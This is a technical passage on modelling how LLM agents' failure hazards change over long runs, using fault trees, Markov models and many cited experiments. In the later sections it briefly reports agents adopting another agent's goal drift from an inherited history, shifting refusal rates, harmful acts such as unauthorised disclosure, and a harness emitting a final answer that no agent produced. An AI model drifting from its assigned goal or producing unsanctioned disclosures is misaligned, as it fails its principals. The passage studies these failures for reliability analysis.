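If errors make later errors more likely, e_t is larger than h_t, and the overall rate moves from h_t towards e_t as more runs contain an error. The table shows this with h_t constant at 1% and e_t constant at 30%.

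| Step | Runs with no earlier error | First-error hazard | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 1% | 96.5% |
| 50 | 61% | 1% | 87.7% |
| 100 | 37% | 1% | 80.7% |

Step accuracy falls by 18 percentage points although the first-error hazard never changes.

Self-conditioning, the tendency of a language model to err more often when its context contains its own earlier errors, raises e_t. It cannot raise h_t, because h_t covers only the first error, which has no earlier errors before it. If a single error ruins the task, the fault tree needs only h_t, and falling step accuracy is no evidence that the agent ages. If the agent can recover, the tree needs both rates. The two-state model in the next section combines them.

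### Self-conditioning in a running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its value and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so one error does not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

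Seven models from the open Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half its runs. A constant first-error hazard would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result. If the first-turn error rate was well below 4.5%, the hazard must have risen within those 15 turns.

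To find out why accuracy falls, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the chat history with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, any loss of accuracy comes from the long context alone. Any further loss as the share of errors grows is self-conditioning.

With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Since no error precedes the turn, this is nearly a direct measurement of h₁₀₀, and the drop is evidence that the first-error hazard rises in those models. Three much larger models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, stayed nearly perfect, so their hazard barely rose over 100 turns. Errors in the history still made them less accurate. For large models that do not reason before answering, nearly all the decline on this task is therefore self-conditioning.

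Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before each answer, behaved differently. The Qwen3 models with thinking enabled were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in their context. They also suggest that the models work out each turn afresh because the context does not keep the reasoning from earlier turns. Telling models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checking filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed.

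The running sum leaves out much of what agents do, such as choosing between plans or undoing a mistake, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text) resembled self-conditioning. These figures cover only failed runs and come from a search for descriptions of repeated mistakes, so they do not measure how much one error raises the risk of the next.

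### Whether agents recover from errors

Errors also tend to follow errors in realistic tasks. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of this gap may be a selection effect, because edits fail more often in files that are hard to edit. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) cites a model by Yang, fitted to results on a software-repair benchmark, in which a retry has 7.1 times the usual error rate if the failed attempt is still in the context.

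Many errors are nevertheless temporary. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error without help recovered from 56.8% of later errors. The rate was 76.0% when the later error was the same type as the earlier one and 47.5% when it was a different type. In *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered when they received explicit error messages, often after many attempts. They did worse when they got no message that something was missing. For example, they left out the last small steps of a long building job.

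Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Instances of the language model Claude read each transcript and recorded where the earliest fault entered. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but no response removed the wrong belief or plan in any run. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't be used to estimate how often agents recover.

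The earliest fault came, at the median, 18% of the way through the run. This could reflect a high hazard early on, but it could also arise because errors make runs longer. The longer a run continues after a fault, the earlier the fault appears as a fraction of the whole. In one example from the same study, an agent sent a question to the wrong colleague and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

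### Measured first-error hazards

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured first-error hazards directly, using a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write a counter, copy a code in capitals, add two integers and copy a random token. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Serval scored each part separately and left the model's own answers in its context, whether right or wrong. The main experiment ran Qwen3-8B 20 times on each of two computers, with thinking mode off.

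The counter made no errors in 8,000 steps on either computer. The error rates for copying the code and adding the integers stayed between 0.4% and 0.5% per step on the first computer, although the data do not rule out a doubling over the run. Only duplicate recognition clearly got worse. The table gives the results from the first computer.

| Measure | Up to step 200 | After step 200 |
|---|---|---|
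| First duplicate-recognition error | 7 in 3,713 steps (0.0019) | 12 in 1,063 steps (0.011) |
| Missed repeats, 5 or 40 steps apart | 7 of 120 | 4 of 100 |
| Missed repeats, 150 steps apart | None in the task | 20 of 80 |
| Missed repeats, 300 steps apart | None in the task | 8 of 80 |
| New codes reported as duplicates | 1 of 3,860 | 39 of 3,740 |
| First duplicate-recognition error, with no earlier error of any kind | 3 in 2,682 steps (0.0011) | 5 in 385 steps (0.013) |

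Part of the rise comes from the task. The model has to recognise codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier only late in the run, and it was no worse then at recognising codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier. Similarly, a pump that fails because its load has increased is not necessarily worn. The false alarms look more like ageing, because new codes are the same kind of item throughout the run, while the number of codes the model has seen and the length of its context increase.

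The hazard in the first row could still include some self-conditioning, because a copying or adding error may precede the first duplicate-recognition error. The last row excludes this by counting only steps with no earlier errors. The hazard still rises about twelvefold, which self-conditioning cannot explain. The second computer gave a similar result, with 2 errors in 2,612 steps and then 5 in 414. The size of the rise is very uncertain because there were only five late errors on each computer. Serval also chose this analysis after seeing the data.

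Serval developed the comparison before and after step 200 partly on three of the 20 runs. Without those three runs, the hazard in the first row still rises, from 0.0022 to 0.012. Larger models did much better. After step 173, the hazard was 0.013 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.00046 for the 32-billion-parameter model. All the models belong to one family and ran in compressed form, without thinking, on a single artificial task. Still, the experiment shows that one agent can have a rising hazard for one kind of error and an apparently constant hazard for another, so a fault tree may need to treat the two kinds of error as separate basic events.

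The shape of the hazard also differs between models. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave eight models a text version of the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one sweet now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take a small reward or keep waiting for a larger one. Taking the small reward ended the episode, so the results give a pure first-event hazard.

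Over 84,540 episodes, agents took the reward in about one case in six. The pooled hazard was 6.2% at the first step and averaged less than 1% a step after that. Individual models fell into three groups:

- GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat hazard.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 were most likely to give in at the start.
- Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had one peak early and another late.

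Some of the early peak in the pooled data probably comes from mixing agents with different hazards. Bogdanov and colleagues told some agents to play a child and others to play an adult, and playing a child multiplied the odds of taking the reward by 8.65. Agents were allowed to take the reward, so the results concern their commitment to a goal more than their skill. Neither this study nor Serval's includes a model released in 2026.

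### Accuracy cliffs in long outputs

Stronger models can also do much worse on long outputs than a constant error rate predicts. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks that repeat one simple operation N times. The models shifted each letter of a string along the alphabet, added long integers, and multiplied strings of Pauli matrices, which come from quantum mechanics and have a short multiplication table. They could not use calculators or code, and an answer counted as correct only if every position was right.

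With a constant, independent error rate β at each position, the chance of a correct answer would be exp(−βN). Hou and colleagues rejected this law on all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high for short outputs and then collapsed, passing 50% at a length between 7 and 344 positions. They describe the collapse with

exp(−β₀ N α^(N−1))

where β₀ is the error rate of a single operation and α, between 1.003 and 1.10 in their fits, measures how quickly errors build up with length. On 14 of the 19 curves, however, a stretched exponential, exp(−(N/N₀)^γ), fitted better. This is the Weibull survival function with shape γ, and a curve steeper than an exponential needs a shape above 1.

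Differences between problems can only flatten such a curve, as with METR's tasks, so the error rate must depend on length in some way, though not necessarily on position within the output. Each length was a separate set of problems, which allows two explanations:

- The error rate rises along each output, for example as 2bi at position i. Adding this up over N positions gives about bN², so the chance of a correct answer is about exp(−bN²).
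- The error rate is the same at every position, but longer problems have a higher one, bN. The total is again bN², and the curve is identical.

The hazard rises within a run only in the first case. Errors would then occur mostly towards the end of the output, whereas in the second case they would be evenly spread, so their positions would distinguish the two. This is Zhao's prefix assumption again, with output length in place of human time.

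Models could solve longer problems when the problems were split into parts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Pauli strings, the length at which accuracy dropped to 50% increased from about 80 to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. A constant error rate would give no such gain, since the chance of getting all k parts right, each of length N/k, is exp(−βN/k)^k = exp(−βN), the same as without splitting. Starting a new part seems to return the agent's error rate to its initial level, as replacing a worn component would. However, models can make mistakes when they combine the parts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, lost 18% of otherwise correct answers at this stage with two parts and 24% with three.

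### Mittal's claim of a rising hazard

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, claims to have observed a rising hazard within runs. The study ran nine models on four artificial tasks of up to 32 steps, for a total of 10,664 runs. In most combinations of model and task, success fell geometrically with the number of steps, as it would under a constant hazard. Mittal bases the claim of a rising hazard on the longer runs, where average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third.

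The conclusion does not follow, because Mittal also reports that agents rarely recovered after an error. If errors persist, step accuracy falls even when the first-error hazard is constant. Suppose that 37% of 32-step runs go wrong at the first step, as a weak model's might, that the other 63% have a constant hazard of 1.3% a step, and that no run recovers. Average accuracy is then 0.58 in the first third and 0.44 in the last, as reported. Yet the pooled first-error hazard falls, from about 38% at the first step to 1.3% afterwards. The example does not fit the whole study, since its average first error comes about a sixth of the way through a run and Mittal reports about a third. But it shows that the two accuracy figures cannot establish whether the hazard rises or falls.

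Another of Mittal's results is better evidence that success decays faster than geometrically. In one task, the agent follows a chain of links and can discover each link only by inspecting the one before. If the hazard were constant and the same for every chain, the success rate at 16 steps would be the square of the rate at 8.

| Model | Success at 8 steps | Success at 16 steps | Prediction for 16 steps |
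|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

All the published success rates for this task are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on 15 attempts. The shortfall for the first two models is too large to be due to chance, but the shortfall for DeepSeek-V3 could be. Some weaker models don't show this pattern, and Qwen2.5-7B did better at 16 steps than at 8. As in the experiments of Hou and colleagues, the longer chains were separate tasks, so they may have been harder from the first step.

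A different problem with Mittal's projections for other benchmarks is that they do not follow from the step reliability given. Mittal uses an average step reliability of 0.61 and the geometric law to project 42% success on tasks of 8 steps and 24% on tasks of 100, but 0.61⁸ is about 2% and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero. No single reliability gives both projections, since 42% at 8 steps requires about 0.90 and 24% at 100 steps requires about 0.986. This could be because Mittal averaged the projections for many models and tasks, in which case the most reliable combinations would account for nearly all the success at 100 steps. In any case, a reader cannot use 0.61 with the geometric law to predict how an agent will do.

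### The claim of faster-than-geometric decay in *Beyond pass@1*

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, make a similar claim about more realistic work. They ran ten open models, including Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The full study includes 23,392 runs. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need to complete them.

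| Human time | Average success |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability decays faster than geometrically, citing two of the weaker models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of long ones. If long tasks are four times as long as short ones, a constant hazard predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%. Mistral Nemo succeeded on 53.5% of short tasks and 12.1% of medium ones. If medium tasks are twice as long as short ones, a constant hazard predicts 28.6%.

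The averages contradict the general claim. With the same fourfold length, a constant hazard predicts a success rate of 0.763⁴, or about 34%, on long tasks, but the observed rate was 50.5%. Raising each model's own success rate to the fourth power and then averaging the results is fairer, but it gives 46%, which is still too low. Eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than this method predicts for them, including Mistral Nemo, which scored 12.1% against a predicted 8%. Of the other two, GLM-4.5 Air fell short by only about two percentage points, well within its margin of error.

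The fourfold length is also only an assumption. Tasks in the long group take a person at least six times as long as those in the short group, and a larger ratio would lower the constant-hazard predictions further. On the other hand, human time is a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8 tool calls. As tasks got longer, average scores, which give partial credit, hardly fell for document work but halved for software engineering.

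As with METR's data, a mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain this slower decay without the hazard falling within any task. Khanal and colleagues attribute the fast decay they see to agents staying wrong after an error. This persistence can reduce success by preventing recovery, but it cannot make the first error happen sooner.

Their data on early failures are more informative. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones. For DeepSeek V3, the figure rose from 2% to 11%. Long tasks were therefore harder from the start, which is direct evidence against treating a long task as a short task that runs for longer.

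### Step count against context length

If an agent ages, its age could be the number of steps it has taken or the amount of text in its context. The two normally grow together, so an experiment has to change one without changing the other.

Mittal tried this with three versions of the same tasks. In the natural version, instructions arrived one at a time and the full history stayed in the context. The compressed version had as many turns but kept only recent history and a short record of the current state. The padded version gave all the instructions in a single prompt. Each time the number of steps doubled, the log-odds of success fell by 0.44 in the natural version, 0.69 in the compressed version and 0.40 in the padded version. Since a shorter context made the decline steeper, Mittal concludes that step count causes the decline.

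But compression can remove information that the agent still needs. Sinha and colleagues got the opposite result on a running-sum task, where models stayed accurate for longer when they were given only the most recent turns. The latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, so shortening the history removes old errors without losing useful information. The two results are compatible if the effect of a shorter context depends on what it leaves out, but neither shows that context length is harmless.

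Serval changed the text and kept the number of steps fixed. With a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs on each computer, although it had never failed without the block. The block had no clear effect on copying or adding. At step 100, the prompt with the block was 6,668 tokens (words or parts of words), only about 14% longer than the 5,860 without it. Without the block, the prompt passed 6,668 tokens soon afterwards and the counter stayed correct to step 400, so total length cannot explain the failures. The position of the irrelevant text, between the model's last answer and the new record, may matter more.

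Two follow-up experiments help explain why. When Serval changed one counter value in the history by 10, the model carried the wrong value forward in all 20 runs, so it was evidently continuing from its own last answer. In the other experiment, a reminder of the correct count before every record prevented errors over 200 steps in all 20 runs, even with the irrelevant block present. The counter failed in 15 runs with the block alone and in 19 with neutral text of the same length as the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of 15 runs, 8 recovered for at least five steps, and 4 of those later went wrong again.

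Very long contexts are a separate cause of failure. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that agents' performance had dropped sharply by the time the context reached about 100,000 tokens, even in models that accept more than a million, and that the type and position of the added text also mattered. The sudden drops in accuracy that Hou and colleagues found came within a few hundred positions, long before the context was full. Wang and colleagues cite a similar result from Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending business for millions of tokens. Every model had runs that broke down, but the breakdowns did not coincide with the context filling up.

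Step and token counts are therefore unreliable measures of an agent's age. Two agents at step 200 may have very different hazards if one has a clean record of the current state and the other has to find it among old errors and irrelevant text. Hours of operation may be a reasonable substitute for wear in a pump, but an analyst would need to know what an agent's context contains to estimate its hazard.

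### Goals and refusals in long contexts

An agent's safety behaviour may also change over a long run, but the few available results do not show a steady decline. In *When Refusals Fail*, adding text to the context changed refusal rates unpredictably. Some models refused significantly more often after a certain amount of added text, perhaps for reasons unrelated to their safety training, so a higher refusal rate does not necessarily mean a safer agent. A failure model in which refusals weaken at a steady rate would get the direction of change wrong for some agents.

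*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested whether agents keep to an assigned goal, maximising the profits of a fictional hedge fund. Recent models largely did so, even under pressure to abandon it. But when they received the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often adopted the drift. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the earlier errors were another agent's. Since the new agent had not yet taken any steps, its failures came from the content of the context it inherited, not from its time in service.

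## Putting an AI agent's changing failure rate into a dynamic fault tree

An agent's failure rate seems to depend more on what its context contains than on how many steps it has taken. A dynamic fault tree can represent this with a few extra states, much as it represents a pump's wear with phases. A pump's log usually records when the pump failed and how long it had run, but for an agent, the analyst must first decide which event counts as a failure and which clock measures the agent's age.

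### Which event to count

The basic event could be the agent's first error, which gives the simplest hazard, but many first errors do no lasting harm. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) distinguishes an error-free history from a correct final answer. A model can correct an early mistake, so the share of correct final answers could be much higher than the share of error-free runs.

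An error that the agent never corrects is closer to a failed task, but its failure time could be either the step where the error entered or the step where the wrong result appeared. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median gap between the two was 67% of the run. Under a priority-AND gate, the choice of step could reverse the order of two events. The step where the error entered is also hard to identify. The step the study identified matched the one that human annotators had marked as decisive in only 40 of 88 runs, partly because the two labels have different definitions.

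For a safety analysis, the natural event to model is a harmful act, such as an unauthorised disclosure. Wang and colleagues class this as a safety failure regardless of the agent's final answer, whereas a malformed tool call that the agent corrects is only a recovered error. Data on harmful acts are scarce. In 92 of their runs, no action touched a shared or third-party system, so such runs cannot be used to estimate a hazard rate for harmful acts.

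Some failures start outside the agent. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A fault tree should give filter stops their own basic event, joined to the agent's errors by an OR gate, because their probability may not depend on the agent's age.

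The agent's own failures may also need to be divided by cause. In Bogdanov and colleagues' marshmallow experiment, impulse accounted for 42.6% of the reasons agents gave for taking the reward in the first six steps, but only 16.0% in the last six. An agent's stated reason is weak evidence of the cause, but if the causes do shift in this way, a single hazard curve mixes the hazards of several causes.

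### Which clock to use

An agent's age can be a number of steps, tokens, minutes of running time or minutes of human work. A hazard that is constant on one of these clocks may change on another. If the hazard is h per step and n is the number of steps completed by time w on another clock, the hazard on that clock is

h · dn/dw

Suppose an agent has a constant 0.01 probability of failing at each step but slows down as its context grows, so that step n takes 1 + n/100 minutes. The hazard per minute starts at 0.01 and falls to 0.005 by step 100, about two and a half hours into the run. It falls only because the agent completes fewer steps per minute.

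The right unit for measuring a failure rate depends on the cause of failure. In Pakniyat's model, token generation pauses while an external tool runs, and tool calls come at irregular token counts. A password can expire during such a pause, so the rate of that failure should be measured per unit of elapsed time. Errors in the agent's own output should be counted per step or token.

For harmful acts, the number of changes the agent makes to outside systems may be a better measure of exposure. In Wang and colleagues' example of an agent waiting for the wrong colleague to reply, the agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. The damage came from its only two external changes, renaming a user account and sending the misdirected message.

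Another weakness of step counts is that errors increase them. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a 20-operation task into one of 80. An agent stuck in a harmless loop adds steps without adding serious failures, which lowers its apparent failure rate per step. Human working time avoids this problem because it is fixed before the run, but it cannot be used to tell when during the run a failure occurred.

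All the basic events in one tree must use the same time unit. If a server fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour and an agent takes 60 steps an hour, the server's rate is about 0.000017 per step. This conversion works if the agent's speed is steady. If its speed varies with the state of its context, the server's rate per step varies too, and the model must include both variations.

### An illustrative two-state agent

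A language model is memoryless in one sense. Pakniyat proves that if a model reads only a limited number of recent tokens, its text generation is a Markov chain whose state is the whole context. This chain has too many states to use in a fault tree. GPT-2-small, a 2019 model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of 1,024 tokens, has more than 10^4,800 possible contexts. An analyst has to reduce these to a few states and hope that the reduced process is still close to Markov.

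The smallest useful reduction has two working states, one for a clean context and one for a context that contains an error. The following rates are illustrative and do not come from any experiment:

- With a clean context, the agent makes a minor error at a rate of 0.01 per step and fails seriously at 0.001.
- After a minor error, it fails seriously at 0.02 per step.

The time to serious failure has a phase-type distribution with two phases. Its initial vector is α = (1, 0), and the rows of its rate matrix T are (−0.011, 0.01) and (0, −0.02). The failure-time formula gives

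F(t) = 1 − (19/9) exp(−0.011t) + (10/9) exp(−0.02t)

The hazard starts at 0.001 because every run begins with a clean context. It rises as a larger share of the surviving runs have an error in their context. The ratio of clean to erroneous contexts among surviving runs approaches 9 to 10, so the hazard approaches (9 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.02)/19, or about 0.011.

Suppose an analyst tests this agent for 10 steps, finds the true failure probability of 1.8%, and assumes a constant rate. The last column shows the resulting predictions.

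| Step | Surviving runs with an error in the context | Hazard per step | Failed seriously | Constant-rate prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.0010 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.0027 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 50 | 29% | 0.0065 | 19% | 9% |
| 100 | 40% | 0.0085 | 45% | 17% |
| 200 | 48% | 0.0101 | 79% | 31% |

By step 100, the agent has failed seriously in 45% of runs, compared with the 17% predicted from the short test. Treating the rates as per-step probabilities instead of continuous-time rates leaves the first figure at 45% and lowers the prediction to 16%. The prediction is too low because the agent's context is clean for most of the short test. A prediction from a 50-step test would still be only 35%.

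Whether the agent ages also depends on which event the analyst counts. For the first error of any kind, minor or serious, the hazard is 0.011 at every step, but for another event the same agent's hazard rises elevenfold.

Instead of running longer tests, the analyst could run a second 10-step test that starts with an error already in the context, as Sinha and colleagues did when they edited chat histories. The agent would fail seriously in 18% of those runs, and the analyst could calculate the rate of 0.02 from that figure. The analyst could estimate the other missing rate by counting minor errors in the first test. This approach assumes that an inserted error has the same effect as one the agent makes itself.

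Recovery makes a large difference. Suppose the agent also clears minor errors at 0.08 per step, correcting four out of five before they lead to serious failure. The hazard then levels off at 0.0028 within about 30 steps, and 23% of runs fail by step 100. A constant rate estimated from a 10-step test still predicts only 15.5%, but one estimated from a 50-step test predicts 22%. A constant rate is therefore a reasonable approximation if recovery is fast and the test lasts much longer than a typical recovery. In a similar calculation by Wang and colleagues with higher error rates, raising the chance of recovery from 0 to 0.25 per step raises the probability of surviving to step 100 from about 0.1 to about 0.6.

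Recovery adds a loop to the chain, but DFTCalc accepts only acyclic distributions. This chain has an exact acyclic equivalent, in which the agent leaves a first phase at rate 0.108, failing directly in 0.9% of cases and otherwise entering a second phase, where it fails at rate 0.0028. These phases do not correspond to clean and erroneous contexts, so the analyst cannot later add a context reset to them.

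Some evidence suggests that an agent can enter a bad state that persists. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) attributes many failures of capable agents to chance departures from the usual solution path. Wang and colleagues report that in Lee's study, with the model and task held fixed, a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual if the previous call was unusual.

An analyst can also estimate hidden states from right and wrong answers alone. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of reasoning or coding questions within a single conversation. In their model, a hidden state changes from one question to the next and determines the chance of a right answer. Allowing several states improved predictions of later answers for Claude on reasoning and for GPT-5.2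 on coding. A run of unusually hard questions could have the same effect, so the hidden state does not necessarily represent errors in the context.

### When a context reset restarts the clock

Suppose the two-state agent, without recovery, restarts with an empty context every 25 steps. If each reset makes it as good as new, its chance of surviving 100 steps is the fourth power of its chance of surviving 25, or about 0.93⁴. The chance of a serious failure by step 100 then drops from 45% to 25%.

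A semi-Markov model fits this case. Its states are the four parts of the run, and it is valid to restart the clock at the beginning of each. The analyst needs only the failure-time distribution for an agent that starts with nothing carried over from earlier parts.

Restarting the clock at a reset is wrong if the error survives outside the context. The agent may have written a false result to a file, a plan or a long-term memory, which it reads again after the reset. If errors always survive this way, resets have no effect and 45% of runs still fail. If each reset has an even chance of removing an existing error, 34% fail. The analyst can repair the semi-Markov model by splitting each part of the run into two states, one with correct files and one with wrong files. The clock can then restart at each reset, because the state records whether the files are still wrong.

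Errors of this kind may be common. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In another 56, they judged that the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and that the restored agent would have repeated it. They based these judgements on transcripts and did not rerun the agents.

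Resets can also cause failures. A restored agent may have no record that an earlier action, such as a payment, has already taken effect, and may repeat it. Wang and colleagues cite UndoBench, a test of recovery in tool-using agents, in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials. A reset may also delete information that the agent still needs. The tree must therefore include a failure probability for each reset as well as a hazard for the steps between resets.

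### Spares, monitors and shared contexts

Errors in the estimated hazard grow when several agents protect one another. The table shows the results of applying the two-state model, again without recovery or resets, to five arrangements over 100 steps. The monitor's row represents a priority-AND gate, and the monitor fails at a constant 0.001 per step. A spare takes over for the remaining steps when the first agent fails seriously.

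| Arrangement | Constant rate from the 10-step test | Two-state model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor fails, then the agent | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Agent and spare, spare starts with an empty context | 1.5% | 7.8% |
| Agent and spare, spare inherits the failed agent's context | 1.5% | 24% |
| Two agents with separate contexts, both fail | 2.9% | 20% |
| Two agents with a shared context, both fail | 2.9% | 30% |

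A spare agent with an empty context is a true cold spare. A spare that inherits the failed agent's transcript starts in the erroneous state, which makes the arrangement three times as likely to fail. The constant-rate model gives the same failure probability in both cases because it doesn't represent the condition of the context.

In the last row, a minor error enters the shared context at a rate of 0.01 per step and raises both agents' hazards at once. Each agent still fails in 45% of runs, as it would with its own context, but the two failures coincide more often. The dependence matters more over shorter periods. Within 10 steps, both agents fail in 0.13% of runs with a shared context, nearly four times the 0.034% for independent agents. If both agents write to the context, errors may also enter it more often, which would increase the risk further.

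A functional dependency gate is too strong here because the shared error only makes failure more likely. With that error as its trigger, the gate would make both agents fail as soon as the error appeared, which happens in 63% of runs by step 100. The analyst instead needs one small chain for the whole group, whose state records the condition of the shared context and which agents still work.

How the agents communicate affects the dependence too. Wang and colleagues cite a 29,000-run experiment in which researchers inserted faults into messages between agents. Groups without a hierarchy, where correct information could reach an agent by another route, still succeeded at 53% of tasks, while groups that worked in sequence or under a coordinator succeeded at about 3%.

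Separate contexts do not guarantee independence either, because the agents may share a model, a prompt and a difficult task. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, treat this as a hidden condition common to all attempts. If p is the chance of success under that condition, and k attempts are independent given p, the probability that all of them fail is the average of (1 − p)^k. This equals the average failure probability raised to the power k when p is constant, and exceeds it when p varies. An AND gate that assumes the agents are independent therefore underestimates this probability when p varies. For GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the earlier rough calculation gives a 44% chance that two attempts both fail, compared with 25% if they were independent.

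### TraceToChain and its two tests

There seems to be no published phase-type or semi-Markov fault tree of a language-model agent. The closest work is TraceToChain, the main subject of Tran-Truong and Le's paper, which fits a Markov chain to records of agent runs. It works in four stages:

1. It describes each step by features such as the type of tool, whether the step was a retry, and any error code.
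2. It groups similar steps into clusters, which become the states of the chain. Typical states are planning, calling a tool and retrying.
3. It counts the moves between states, and from each state to final success or failure. It adds one to every count, so that a move missing from a small sample does not get a probability of zero.
4. It divides the counts by their totals to obtain transition probabilities, and attaches a margin of uncertainty to each.

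The resulting model could serve as a basic event because it has a final failure state. It also has a final success state, so the failure may never occur, just as a priority-AND gate never fails if its inputs fail in the wrong order.

Tran-Truong and Le require the chain to pass two tests before they use it. The first, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between the distribution of steps to success in the successful runs and the distribution the chain predicts. The second checks whether the next state depends on the last two states or only on the current one, using the Akaike information criterion, which favours a better fit but penalises extra parameters.

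The tests can give different results. Tran-Truong and Le generated 15 sets of artificial runs in which the next state depended on the last two. The Akaike criterion rejected a first-order chain for all 15 sets, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected it for none. The combined procedure made no false rejections on 30 sets generated from a first-order chain.

The first test can miss this memory. Suppose an agent switches between planning and tool calls in a pattern that depends on its last two steps, but has a 10% chance of finishing at every step, whichever state it is in. The number of steps to success then has the same distribution whatever the pattern, so a test based only on finishing times cannot detect the memory. The Akaike criterion can, because it is calculated from the sequence of moves between states.

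Both tests could still miss the ageing that matters for a fault tree. Suppose the two-state agent finishes its task at a constant rate of 0.05 per step, and its records look the same whether or not the context contains an error. TraceToChain would then produce a chain with only one working state. The last two labels would always be identical, so the Akaike criterion would not detect any memory. The true and fitted distributions of success times would differ by at most about 0.01, but with 300 runs the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects the chain only if the gap is about 0.08 or more. Yet the fitted chain has a constant failure rate of 0.0034 per step, so the probability of a serious failure in a 100-step task is 29%, compared with 45% in the two-state model. A test of failure times would check for ageing more directly, but it would require many long runs that end in failure.

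Tran-Truong and Le's main validation covers seven agent designs, with 400 runs each. They fitted a chain to half the runs and compared its predictions with the other half. The predicted and observed probabilities of success within a given number of steps differed by at most 0.053, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test accepted every chain. But all the runs were synthetic and came from Markov chains with added noise. The validation therefore shows that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain when there is one, but not whether real agents behave like one. The public failure data on which they modelled the designs lack the step-level features that TraceToChain needs. Tran-Truong and Le name semi-Markov and hidden Markov models as the next options when the tests reject a chain.
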